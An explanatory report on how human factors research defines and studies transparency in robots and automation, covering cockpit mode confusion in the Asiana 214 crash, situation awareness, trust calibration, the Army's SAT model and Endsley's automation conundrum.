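# What transparency means in human factors research on robots and automation

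## Why operators misread automation, and the terms used to study it

In human factors research, transparency is the quality of a robot or automated system that lets the person working with it understand what it is doing. Human factors is the study of how people use machines and how to design machines to suit them. Much of its work on transparency concerns aircraft, military command and nuclear control rooms, where someone who misreads a machine may have only seconds to recover. Researchers agree that people need transparency but define it differently, so a system designed to meet one definition can fall short of another.

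In this report, an *agent* is a robot or software system that pursues goals with some independence from its operator. The *operator* is the person who supervises, directs or works alongside the agent.

### Supervising a machine that changes modes

The operator's difficulty begins when automation changes the job. A pilot who flies by hand moves the controls and feels what the aircraft does. In a highly automated cockpit, the pilot enters targets (an altitude, a speed, a route), picks a *mode*, which determines how the automation will pursue them, and then watches. Researchers call this supervisory control. The person sets goals and steps in when something goes wrong, while the machine handles moment-to-moment control.

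Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of studies for NASA, described what cockpit automation demands of pilots. The flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner from takeoff through landing, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. They had to know how each one behaved and keep track of which was active. In older automation, the mode changed only when a pilot changed it. Newer systems also switched modes by themselves, for instance on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot could therefore make an error just by failing to notice a change and intervene. Sarter and Woods quote Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, on the questions pilots most often ask on these flight decks: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add the question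 of how the crew got into that mode.

The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 did not notice in time that the automation had stopped controlling their airspeed. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude he had selected earlier, so the automation began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. Neither he, the instructor beside him, nor the observer behind them noticed, and the speed fell below the proper 137 knots. The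 crew became aware of the trouble at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

All three pilots missed a ten-second annunciation of the mode change, according to a Flight Safety Foundation article on a talk by two of the investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox. Bramble said they missed it because the instructor was busy with the flaps when the pilot flying selected the mode, the pilot did not call out his selection, and the training flight had blurred who was responsible for what. The crew also saw no reason to look. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would take speed control back after he overrode it by hand, and that an automatic "wakeup" feature would guarantee a safe minimum speed. The 777 had such a feature, but it did not work in HOLD.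 A ground instructor told investigators that he had warned the accident pilot's class about this exception.

The NTSB's full accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), gives an example of what pilots had to know about the automation. Each pilot has a switch for a flight director, which shows pitch and roll guidance. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots. The board named the crew's handling of the descent first among the causes of the crash. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, as a contributing factor, along with fatigue and poor supervision.

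Other pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator study. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission full of difficult situations involving the automation. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65 percent did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, and so did not disengage it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Fourteen believed that at least one wrong method would get them out of the automatic approach mode. Because the scenario was designed to be difficult, these rates are a poor guide to how often pilots lose track of the automation on an ordinary flight, but they do show that a licence and line experience did not prevent these mistakes in difficult situations.

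### Situation awareness and mental models

The usual term for what the Asiana crew lacked is *situation awareness* (SA). Mica Endsley, an engineer, gave the standard definition in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of research needs for military teams that include AI, builds on it. Under this definition, a person perceives the relevant elements of a situation (level 1), comprehends what they mean (level 2), and projects what will happen to them in the near future (level 3). On flight 214, level 1 would have been seeing that the display read HOLD. Level 2 would have been understanding that nothing was now controlling airspeed, and level 3 would have been foreseeing that the aircraft would get too slow to fly the approach. The crew failed at level 1. Given what the pilot flying believed, he might well have failed at level 2 even if he had read the display.

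*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, reaches nearly the same division as Endsley's levels by studying mode confusion alone. It traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, having difficulty understanding how that mode behaves, and having difficulty predicting. The match is some evidence that Endsley's levels correspond to real points where understanding fails. The National Academies also cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance.

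Situation awareness concerns the present, whereas a *mental model* is a person's lasting picture of how a system works, which changes slowly through training and experience. The two are easy to confuse because each depends on the other. Sarter and Woods point out that a mode indication is a kind of raw data, and that pilots need a mental model to interpret it as information about what the aircraft will do. They therefore identify two sources of trouble, "buggy mental models" and "opaque indications". Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, which looks back over twenty years of such research, still lists inadequate mental models and poor feedback among the main contributors to mode errors.

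The distinction matters in practice because the obvious remedy for a bad model is training and the obvious remedy for an opaque indication is a better display, though neither is as dependable as it seems. Of the pilots who mishandled the aborted takeoff, 15 percent could correctly describe the active modes in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert, meaning that the pilots had it but could not use it when they needed it. The Asiana pilot's warning in ground school appears to be another example, if the instructor remembered the class correctly. The National Academies committee expects training to become even less dependable, because a system that learns after people have been trained on it can drift away from their model of it. The committee wants systems to display more about themselves to compensate.

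### Trust, and when it fits the machine

In their review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides how much people rely on automation when complexity and unforeseen situations make it impractical to understand the system completely. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

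Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See define *misuse* as relying on automation inappropriately after unknowingly violating an assumption it depends on. *Disuse* is rejecting automation that could have done the job, as when an operator switches off a reliable alarm because an earlier one gave false warnings. The Asiana crew's reliance on an autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed was misuse. It also shows why Lee and See warn against reducing reliance to a choice between engaging and disengaging automation. The pilot flying had already disconnected the autopilot but was still relying on the autothrottle, whose behavior had changed because of what he did to override the autopilot.

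What should trust rest on? Lee and See give three bases:

- *Performance* is what the automation does: how reliably it has worked, and how well it is working now.
- *Process* is how it does it, and whether that method suits the situation.
- *Purpose* is why it exists, meaning what its designers built it to do and whether the operator is using it for that.

A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The Asiana pilot was right about the purpose of the wakeup feature, which was to guard against low speed, but wrong about its process. Telling him more about its purpose would only have strengthened a belief that was about to mislead him. So a designer who wants calibrated trust has to ask which basis the operator is missing, because adding other information may make matters worse.

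A rise in trust is weak evidence that a system has become more transparent. The National Academies describe studies in which explanations from automated systems raised trust and the risk of over-reliance, even when the explanations gave no meaningful new information. People can trust a system because it sounds fluent or familiar. An experiment on transparency therefore has to show that people came to rely on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which an average trust score cannot show.

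### Seeing through and seeing into

The word *transparent* is also confusing, because engineers have used it for automation in two senses that call for nearly opposite designs. It can mean that operators use the automation without noticing it, the way people look through a clean window. It can also mean that operators can see how the automation works, as when a journalist asks a committee for more transparency.

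In a 2019 report for the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme based in Norway, Gyrd Skraaning, Greg Jamieson, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and a fourth author distinguished two senses of transparency. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) develops the distinction further. *Seeing-through* transparency belongs to fields such as teleoperation, in which a person works a machine from a distance. The ideal there is technology so well designed that the operator seems to act on the task directly, without noticing the equipment. *Seeing-into* transparency is the principle that the operator should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Human factors research has adopted this second meaning. *A Review of Transparency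 (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) starts from the difficulty people have working with automation whose inner workings are hidden, and compares four models that guide designers on what to disclose, how, and when.

The same ambiguity appears in philosophy. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart use "transparency-in-use" for tools that disappear from the user's attention and "reflective transparency" for tools whose workings people can examine. They cite Michael Wheeler's argument that neither implies the other. A user may understand exactly how a device works but have to attend to it because it is broken, or may use a device effortlessly without being able to understand its workings.

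Seeing-through design, which hides automation from its users, can be appropriate. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car without the driver's involvement and saves thousands of lives a year. They see little technical reason to show drivers how it works, and they warn that too much seeing-into can overload operators and distract them from their main task. But it is dangerous to hide automation that people will one day have to deal with, as Boeing did with the flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. To reduce confusion over the word "transparency", they suggest calling the seeing-into kind "apparency", a term from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, though they keep writing "transparency" in most of the text.

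Skraaning and colleagues also borrow the metaphors of the glass box, whose contents the operator can see, and the black box, whose contents are hidden. Under the glass box they place the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts what an agent should display; Joseph Lyons's model for human-robot interaction; and a model from the theory of joint activity, where each party's actions depend on the other's. They add in a footnote that an operator may see everything in a glass box but be unable to control it. All three models are meant to let operators see into the automation, but grouping them together doesn't explain what that requires.

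Researchers have defined transparency in three ways. Under the first definition, an agent is transparent when its interface gives the operator the right information about what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Under the second, an agent is transparent when it behaves predictably enough for people to anticipate its actions and plan around them. The third and most demanding definition requires mutual understanding, which means that the agent must also have a usable picture of the person, and each must be able to make its goals and state clear to the other.

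## Transparency as information on an interface

The SAT model, proposed by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014, is the clearest case of transparency defined as a property of an interface. The army wanted soldiers to work beside robots and one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) began from the finding that operators sometimes doubt an agent's actions because they cannot tell what state it is in or why it acted. They proposed working out what an operator needs to know about an agent and showing that on the screen.

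### The definition, clause by clause

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as "the descriptive quality of an interface", which makes it a property of the interface. If two soldiers supervised identical robots running identical software, the robot with the better display would be more transparent under this definition. The definition does not apply to an agent without an interface, even if people can guess its next move after watching it for a week. The word "descriptive" adds little, and Chen (2021) omitted it when repeating the definition in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*.

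The definition requires an interface that can "afford an operator's comprehension", meaning make it possible, as a handle makes gripping possible. An operator must be able to understand the agent from the display, but an interface can meet the definition even if a particular operator does not.

The last clause lists what the operator should be able to comprehend: the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. These all concern the agent, whereas Endsley's situation awareness covers everything relevant in the surroundings, which for a pilot includes other aircraft, mountains and warning lights. A soldier could understand a robot completely and still lack situation awareness because they had not seen an enemy on the next ridge.

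### What goes on each level

The SAT model sorts the information into three levels:

- *Level 1* is the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
- *Level 2* is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent takes into account, such as fuel, terrain and risk.
- *Level 3* is what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is.

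In her 2021 slides, Chen rephrased the levels as questions. Level 1 covers the present situation and the agent's aim, level 2 covers why the agent has chosen its course, and level 3 covers what is likely to follow. Wiener found pilots asking similar questions about cockpit automation.

In a phone's navigation app, for example, the new route on the map is level 1, the traffic jam given as the reason for it is level 2, and the arrival time is level 3. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, use the same kind of app to show what such displays leave out. The app tells the driver about the slowdown but doesn't show how it weighed one route against another or how wrong the arrival time might be.

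Chen and colleagues took the number and order of the levels from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Much of the levels' content comes from the *beliefs-desires-intentions* framework, a way of building and describing software agents. An agent's beliefs are the information it holds about the world, its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. The agent updates its beliefs as new information arrives, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. Chen and colleagues cite Rao and Georgeff (1995) for the framework. That paper described an air-traffic management system of this kind, then under test at Sydney airport.

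Cha and colleagues place desires and intentions at level 1 and beliefs at level 2. The operator therefore sees what the agent has decided before seeing the beliefs that led to the decision, which is roughly the reverse of the order in which the agent forms them. This order suits someone who may have to stop the agent, because the decision is more urgent than the beliefs behind it.

The terms purpose, process and performance come from Lee and See. Lee later proposed that a system should show all three, along with their history, in simplified form, and Chen and colleagues put them at level 1. Lee and See used purpose to cover what the designers built the system to do, but at level 1 it means only the agent's current goal. A display can therefore show that a vehicle is searching a route for threats without showing that its designers never meant it to search at night. That warning would have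 to come at level 3, which includes the agent's limitations. The levels also overlap, since the history of past performance is listed under both level 2 and level 3.

Uncertainty is the hardest part of level 3 to display. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues advise designers to consider ranges instead of single numbers, to prefer graphics, and to train people to read them. They also advise military designers to show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take greater risks when a choice is framed as losses. This last recommendation is a little awkward for a theory of transparency, because both figures carry the same information and the designer is choosing between them for their effect on the operator's decision.

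### Why an operator may not need all three

Endsley's levels build on one another. The Asiana crew could not work out what HOLD meant for their airspeed until they had noticed that the aircraft was in HOLD. Chen and colleagues describe their own levels as different aspects of transparency and say a display may not need all of them. They say an operator short of time, for example, may need only the agent's proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3) to decide well enough. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues go further and call the levels independent in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018).

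Endsley's levels are stages in a person's understanding, whereas the SAT levels are categories of information. A designer can therefore show an agent's prediction on a screen without showing the agent's reasons.

But hiding an agent's reasons can keep the operator from correcting its plan. In an example from Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, an agent has planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the display shows the constraints, the operator can tell the agent to drop that one and plan again. If it shows only the plan and the likely result, the operator may accept a poor plan because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Leaving out level 2 is safest when the operator knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, but then the operator also has less to contribute.

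There is little evidence on how much harm skipping the reasons does in practice. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, covers five sets of experiments. In all of them, the researchers added information step by step, with reasoning before any projections, so nobody saw actions and outcomes without reasons. The time-pressure example therefore rests on argument. Letting operators choose the level of transparency doesn't seem to help. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that people who could choose their own level did no better than people with a fixed one.

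### The Autonomous Squad Member's display

The Autonomous Squad Member is a robotic mule, a small ground vehicle that carries supplies for an infantry squad on foot and travels on its own to a rally point. Army researchers studied it in simulation. Its software weighs competing priorities, such as completing the mission and saving resources for later, then picks an action, such as continuing, driving around an obstacle or taking cover, and predicts the resources it will use. Since the soldiers with it might come under fire at any moment, the designers wanted a display that a soldier could read at a glance.

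Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested an early version of the interface. Four icons showed the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications in green, yellow or red (level 1). Zones on the map marked shelling, communications and terrain (level 2). A red shelling zone meant possible enemy fire, and a green one meant possible supporting fire from friendly units. A second set of icons showed the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route, and faded colours marked anything uncertain (level 3).

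The zones explain little of the robot's reasoning. They show which conditions might affect the robot, but the soldier has to guess how each one influenced its choice of route. The next version addressed part of this problem by adding a small panel with icons for the robot's current action, its main motive and the outcome it predicted. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports the main experiment on this version. The elements of this later display correspond to the levels as follows.

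| Element | What it shows the soldier | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Map position and resource indicators | Where the robot is and what resources it has left | 1 |
| Squad icon | What the robot takes the squad to be doing | 1 |
| Hazard and event icons | What the robot has detected nearby | 1 |
| Action icon | What the robot is doing now | 1 |
| Motive icon | The priority that counts most, such as time or resources | 2 |
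| Outcome icon with red blocks | Predicted loss of a resource: one block for low, two for moderate, three for severe | 3 |
| Faded block | A further loss that may or may not happen | 3 (uncertainty) |
| Field around a hazard icon | Larger and fainter when the robot is unsure where the hazard is | 3 (uncertainty) |

For example, one solid block and one faded block beside a battery symbol mean that the robot will certainly lose one level of energy and may lose a second.

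The early display classed hazards as constraints on the robot's reasoning, and the later one moved them to the level for what the robot perceives. Both classifications make sense, because rough ground is something the robot detects and also a reason for it to go around. The levels are therefore more useful for describing what a soldier can learn from a display element than for deciding how to classify it.

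A third version added a row of icons showing the reason for each item in the panel, such as a loud noise or the need to save energy. In the experiment on this version, the researchers sometimes had the robot misinterpret the squad's actions. When the soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, the robot responded as if they had dropped to the ground under fire. A soldier who could see only the robot's action would find this baffling, but one who could also see its interpretation of the squad's behavior would have a good chance of spotting the mistake.

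The panel was designed to fit the SAT model, but it covers level 2 with a single motive icon. The icon shows the system's leading priority, but not how the system weighed that priority against the others. Cha and colleagues, including Barnes and Chen, who had helped develop the model, criticize this omission and suggest letting users call up the information when they want it.

### Four elements that ask for more than a display

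The 2014 report also contains a second account of transparency. Drawing on earlier work that includes a planning tool for military transport, Chen and colleagues write that four features have characterised automation transparency:

- *Observability* means that operator and automation share a frame of reference.
- *Directability* means that the operator can change the automation's assumptions and guide how it solves the problem.
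- *Adaptability* means committing resources a step at a time and keeping options open in case circumstances change.
- *Broadening* means that the operator can compare several solutions by asking "what if".

They want all four in the user interface.

Observability fits their own definition, as it is close to what the three levels are for. Broadening fits fairly well, because an operator who sees how the plan changes under different conditions learns something about how the agent reasons. Directability is harder to fit, since it concerns what the operator can do to the agent, and the definition mentions only comprehension. Adaptability is harder still, because an operator could understand a plan that holds no vehicles in reserve just as well as one that does.

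Chen and colleagues could answer that the four features are aids to transparency, since they want them in the interface "to promote transparency". This is plausible for directability, because people learn how a system works by changing its settings. Cha and colleagues describe an interface by Shaikh and Goodrich in which the user mixes colours standing for "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" to set a robot's priorities in planning a path. A user who adds more "safely" and sees the path bend away from danger both steers the robot and learns about its trade-offs. The defence does not work for adaptability, which Chen and colleagues seem to have carried over from the earlier list.

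Soldiers could see the squad robot's top priority on its display but could not change it. Without such controls, the display could be transparent under the 2014 definition but was still incomplete under the four-part list. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add the controls later, as part of a revision of the model that lets information pass in both directions.

### When the display is full and the operator understands nothing

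The Asiana crash illustrates the main objection to treating transparency as a property of the interface. The cockpit displayed the change to HOLD, but the crew missed it. A display could in principle show all three SAT levels and still leave its operator just as uninformed.

Chen and colleagues could reply that their definition requires an interface to "afford" comprehension, so a screen too crowded to read in the time available is not transparent, whatever it contains. They also never treat more information as better in itself. They warn that additions to a display give the operator more to read and process, and they suggest reducing this load with integrated graphics and by having the software calculate the chances of success. Cha and colleagues say explicitly that choosing the right information is only part of designing an effective interface.

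The reply works, but it makes transparency much harder to check. A designer can check whether a display shows goals, reasons and predictions, but whether it enables comprehension depends on who is looking, what training they have had and what else they are doing, and the definition mentions only "an operator". The 777's mode display probably enabled comprehension for a rested pilot who knew how HOLD behaved and was watching the panel, but probably not for a crew busy with the flaps, one of whom misunderstood the autothrottle.

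Bhaskara avoids the difficulty by defining transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention, though the review cites Chen and colleagues in support. By that definition, the Asiana autothrottle was not transparent to its crew. But any display would also become less transparent whenever its operator looked away, so the definition is useless to a designer deciding what to build.

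It seems better to keep the word "afford", state first which operators and conditions the display is for, and then test it on such people. Chen and colleagues provide a way to score the test using signal detection theory, which separates the ways of being right and wrong about a signal. Accepting an agent's correct suggestion is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a false alarm, and overriding it with something better is a correct rejection. They add another kind of error, which is replacing a wrong suggestion with another wrong one. A transparent interface should produce more hits and correct rejections, but not necessarily more trust. Chen and colleagues write that people should trust an unreliable agent less once they can see that it is unreliable.

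Good decisions are only indirect evidence of comprehension, because an operator can decide well by following an accurate estimate of success without understanding the plan. Boyce and colleagues measured comprehension more directly by stopping the simulation and asking questions such as why the robot's resources had fallen. Adding projections and uncertainty to a display that already showed the zones did not significantly improve answers to those questions.

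Comprehension may not be enough if the operator can't act on it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which makes recommendations to companies that build and use AI agents, asks builders to choose cues that suit the domain, the task and the user. It also warns that people need the time, authority and resources to act on what they find. The 2014 definition includes no time limit for comprehension. The Asiana crew became aware of the trouble but acted too late to climb away.

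## Endsley's guidance on understandable and predictable systems

A better display would have only partly helped the Asiana crew, because some of their trouble came from how the autothrottle behaved. An older definition of transparency covers that behaviour. In a 2003 handbook on designing for situation awareness, Endsley, Bolté and Jones defined transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system".

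The 777's wakeup feature, which guarded against low speed but did not work in HOLD, shows how the 2003 definition differs from the SAT definition. Suppose Boeing had made the feature work in HOLD without changing any screens. The interface would be no better, so the change would not count as an increase in transparency under the SAT definition. Under the 2003 definition, the autothrottle would have become more transparent, because a pilot who expected the feature to work in HOLD would now be right. The software change should not count as an improvement to the interface, although a defender of the SAT model could argue that the same screen now affords more comprehension because there is less to comprehend.

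Better screens also count as transparency improvements under the 2003 definition, since a system's interface is part of the system. The definition is wider than the SAT model's, but it gives designers less guidance because, unlike the SAT model, "understandable and predictable" doesn't list what to display.

A system can be understandable or predictable without being both. People can predict that a lift will stop at the floor they chose without understanding how it orders its stops. An operator may understand that a route planner trades fuel against time but be unable to predict which route it will pick. Neither system is fully transparent under the 2003 definition, which requires both qualities.

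Endsley chaired the National Academies committee that wrote *Human-AI Teaming*. In 2022 the committee adopted the 2003 definition and added most of the SAT definition to it. Chen and colleagues had written about an interface's ability to support comprehension, whereas the committee wrote about the AI system's ability.

### What, why and what next

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), a set of slides for a talk, attaches a question to each part of the definition. Understandability answers "What is it doing?" and predictability answers "What will it do next?" Endsley put the remaining question, why the system is doing it, under the heading "System Transparency". This is slightly inconsistent with her 2003 usage, in which transparency was the name for the whole definition. The three questions are nearly the ones Wiener heard from pilots, and they roughly follow the three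 levels of situation awareness.

A car that steers itself might slow down on an open motorway because its software has mistaken a lorry in the next lane for one moving into its path. The driver can feel the car slowing, but may not know why, or whether it will brake harder or return to its set speed. Knowing what the car will do next is enough for the driver to decide whether to step in, but the driver needs to know the reason to spot the mistake, press the accelerator and learn when to expect the same thing again.

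A year later, Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, listed further things an operator needs to understand, including what the system knows and does not know about the situation, and whether it can handle present and upcoming conditions or the operator has to intervene. Her example was the Boeing 737 MAX, with its MCAS flight-control software and the warning that two sensors disagree about the wing's angle to the airflow. In both crashes, MCAS pushed the nose down because one such sensor gave a false reading. A pilot who knew only that the software was lowering the nose would have missed the important fact that its data were bad.

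A system may be unable to warn users that it is near its limits, because a display can only show a warning if the software generates one. The National Academies committee asks for research on systems that are near their limits and cannot detect it.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley's guidance is based on a problem she calls the automation conundrum. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over manually. A system has more automation when it automates more functions, or automates them for longer periods, at higher levels or over longer sequences of tasks.

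One cause is that an operator who has seen the automation work many times has good reason to look at something else. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society about Endsley's paper *From Here to Autonomy*, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom, and notes that all of them get worse as the automation gets better. Another cause is reduced engagement, because people take in less of a process when they only watch it than when they carry it out. Automation can also remove feedback that the operator used to get from doing the job. When something goes wrong, the operator is slow to notice it and slow to work out what is happening, which delays taking over.

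Figures in Endsley's 2018 slides show what this could mean for a driver. In California in 2015, Waymo's test cars drove 1,244 miles per disengagement (each time a person took over from the automation). By 2017 the figure was 5,596 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have taken over about ten times a year at the 2015 rate and about twice at the 2017 rate. The later car is much better, but its driver has less practice at taking over and less reason to watch. Removing the driver, as Waymo has since done, is one way to avoid the conundrum.

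The conundrum concerns the operator's chance of catching a failure, so more automation does not necessarily make a system less safe. Suppose a system fails 100 times in some period and its operators catch 90 of the failures, letting 10 through. An improved version fails only 20 times. If inattention lowers the operators' success rate to 60 percent, 8 failures get through and the system is slightly safer. If it lowers the rate to 40 percent, 12 get through and the system is less safe. Christopher Wickens describes a related pattern, the lumberjack effect, in which automation improves routine performance but can lead to more catastrophic outcomes in unusual situations.

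Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation and interact with it correctly. A review she also cites found that poor understanding of automation and poor transparency of its behaviour were two of the biggest factors in automation accidents. These studies show that the problem is real, but a count of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one, so it can't show whether the benefits of automation outweigh the harms.

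In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue that extended use of AI degrades the cognitive capacities that oversight requires. They add that guidelines and interface messages tell users to review or double-check outputs, but products give them almost no means of doing it well. Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people need more skill when they work with automation, even though their skills decay as they use it. Loss of skill is a harder problem for transparency than loss of attention, because seeing a plan more clearly won't restore a person's ability to judge it.

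### Transparency as one guideline among several

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), transparency is one item in a set of guidelines for keeping operators aware and able to step in. The press release gives these among others:

- Use automation only where necessary, so that people stay engaged.
- Make it consistent.
- Integrate information to improve awareness.
- Fit it to users' goals and mental models.
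- Make mode changes highly obvious (salience).
- Make it transparent, meaning understandable and predictable.
- Keep it simple.

The 2018 slides add support for mode transitions, both when the operator engages the automation and when control comes back unexpectedly.

Salience needs to be listed separately because an operator who misses a mode change, as the Asiana crew did, gains nothing from a display that explains it. In the 2019 slides, Endsley also asks for persistence, by which she means presenting and reinforcing information continuously. Support for transitions would have mattered on flight 214, where the pilot triggered the mode change without knowing it.

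Some of the guidelines conflict. Adding information to make a system understandable can overload the operator, which the guidelines are also meant to prevent. Simplifying the system avoids this conflict because it leaves less to display and learn. A designer who treats transparency purely as a matter of display is likely to overlook that option. Consistency is also difficult to maintain in a system that learns, because each improvement can make its behaviour differ from what the operator expects.

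Endsley accepts in the 2023 paper that even when an AI is transparent, people who rely on it and direct their attention elsewhere may not notice a problem that needs them, particularly in continuous tasks such as driving. She therefore wants people to keep a meaningful share of the work and to have the means to correct the system in time. Similarly, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) apply the conundrum to safety-critical systems in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene in it, and that transparency supplies only the knowledge.

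### Six months in a Tesla

Endsley applied these ideas in a study of driving published in 2017. She drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences with its automated features, including assessments of her situation awareness and problems with the automation. She had problems with driver training, forming a mental model of the system, mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and distraction.

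Her situation awareness became more variable rather than steadily declining. Endsley explains in the 2023 paper that a driver using an autopilot can look around more, so awareness may be better at times, but at other times it may be worse because of complacency, poor engagement and too little information about what the autopilot is doing. An average score could therefore stay level, or even rise, while the worst moments get worse, and those moments matter most if one coincides with a failure.

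The guidelines point to different remedies for the problems she recorded. In a hypothetical car, the automation stops steering when the driver turns the wheel but keeps controlling speed. A driver who swerves around an obstacle may believe that both functions are off and be surprised when the car accelerates. A conspicuous signal would show that automated steering has stopped (salience), and a steady display would show that speed control is still active and what its target speed is (understandability and predictability). The designer could also prevent the confusion by making both functions switch off together. None of these changes would do much about distraction, which depends on how much the driver still has to do.

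The study had one participant, its author, who had also set the standard definition of situation awareness. Most drivers would presumably be less alert to the problem. Her ratings of her own awareness are weak evidence, because people often don't know what they have missed. In the 2023 paper, Endsley summarises her meta-analysis of 37 studies, in which she found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their situation awareness and objective measures of it.

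A larger study of Tesla drivers, which Endsley cites in the same paper, fits that pattern. In that study, 46 percent of the drivers believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency, 21 percent over-reliance and 15 percent mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Endsley reads this as a contradiction between what the drivers believed and what they did. It could also reflect the variability she had noticed in her own driving, if some drivers remembered the good stretches and others the bad ones. Self-reports can't distinguish between the two explanations.

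### Awareness of the task, the agent and the team

The Tesla driver has to keep track of the road, the car's software and the division of work between driver and car. Endsley's 2023 framework for human-AI teams has a separate term for each kind of situation awareness (SA). *Taskwork SA* is the awareness of the world and the system that a person needs to do the job. *Agent SA* is the awareness of the AI that a person needs to oversee it. *Teamwork SA* is the awareness needed to coordinate the human's work with the AI's.

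The Asiana crew lacked all three. They did not notice their falling airspeed in time (taskwork), did not know that the autothrottle was in HOLD (agent), and were on a training flight that had made it unclear who was responsible for what (teamwork). The SAT model mainly supports agent SA. A perfect SAT display for the autothrottle might have saved the flight, because the autothrottle's state explained the falling speed, but it would not have shown the two pilots which of them was supposed to be watching.

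Endsley's list of what a system should show is long because it has to support three kinds of awareness. It includes the information the AI perceives, its interpretations and projections, its mode, its goals and assigned functions, how well it is performing, how well it can handle present and coming situations, and the actions it expects to take. She also wants the system to show sources, reliability and confidence. This is far more than the short phrase of 2003 suggests, and it would be hard to fit on the Autonomous Squad Member's display. Because Endsley also says to keep mental load low, designers have to choose what to show, and the list alone doesn't show them how. Her answer is situation awareness-oriented design, which starts from what people in a particular job need to be aware of. She again uses automated driving in a Tesla as her example.

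Teamwork SA also broadens the 2003 definition in another way, because coordination depends on what the AI can detect about the human. Endsley writes that teaming will require much more two-way information, with an AI able to monitor human performance. The subject is still current. The National Academies announced a webinar for 29 September 2026, *Trust and Transparency in Human-AI Teams*, with Endsley and Lyons among the speakers. The announced topics included how humans and AI can develop the shared understanding they need to coordinate.

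### Display transparency and explainability

In her 2019 slides, Endsley contrasts transparency with explainability. She wrote that explanations often concern past events, focus on why they happened, and are separate from the system's actions and outputs. Transparency works in real time, covers everything that shared situation awareness requires, and belongs in the operator's interface.

In its 2022 report, the National Academies committee kept Endsley's distinction but used the terms differently, making AI transparency the broader term for two parts. *Display transparency* gives a real-time understanding of what the AI is doing. *Explainability* gives information, looking backward, about the logic or reasoning behind its actions or recommendations. Someone who reads that an operator needs "transparency" therefore needs to check which usage the author has in mind. Because Endsley chaired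 the committee, its report is not independent support for her distinction.

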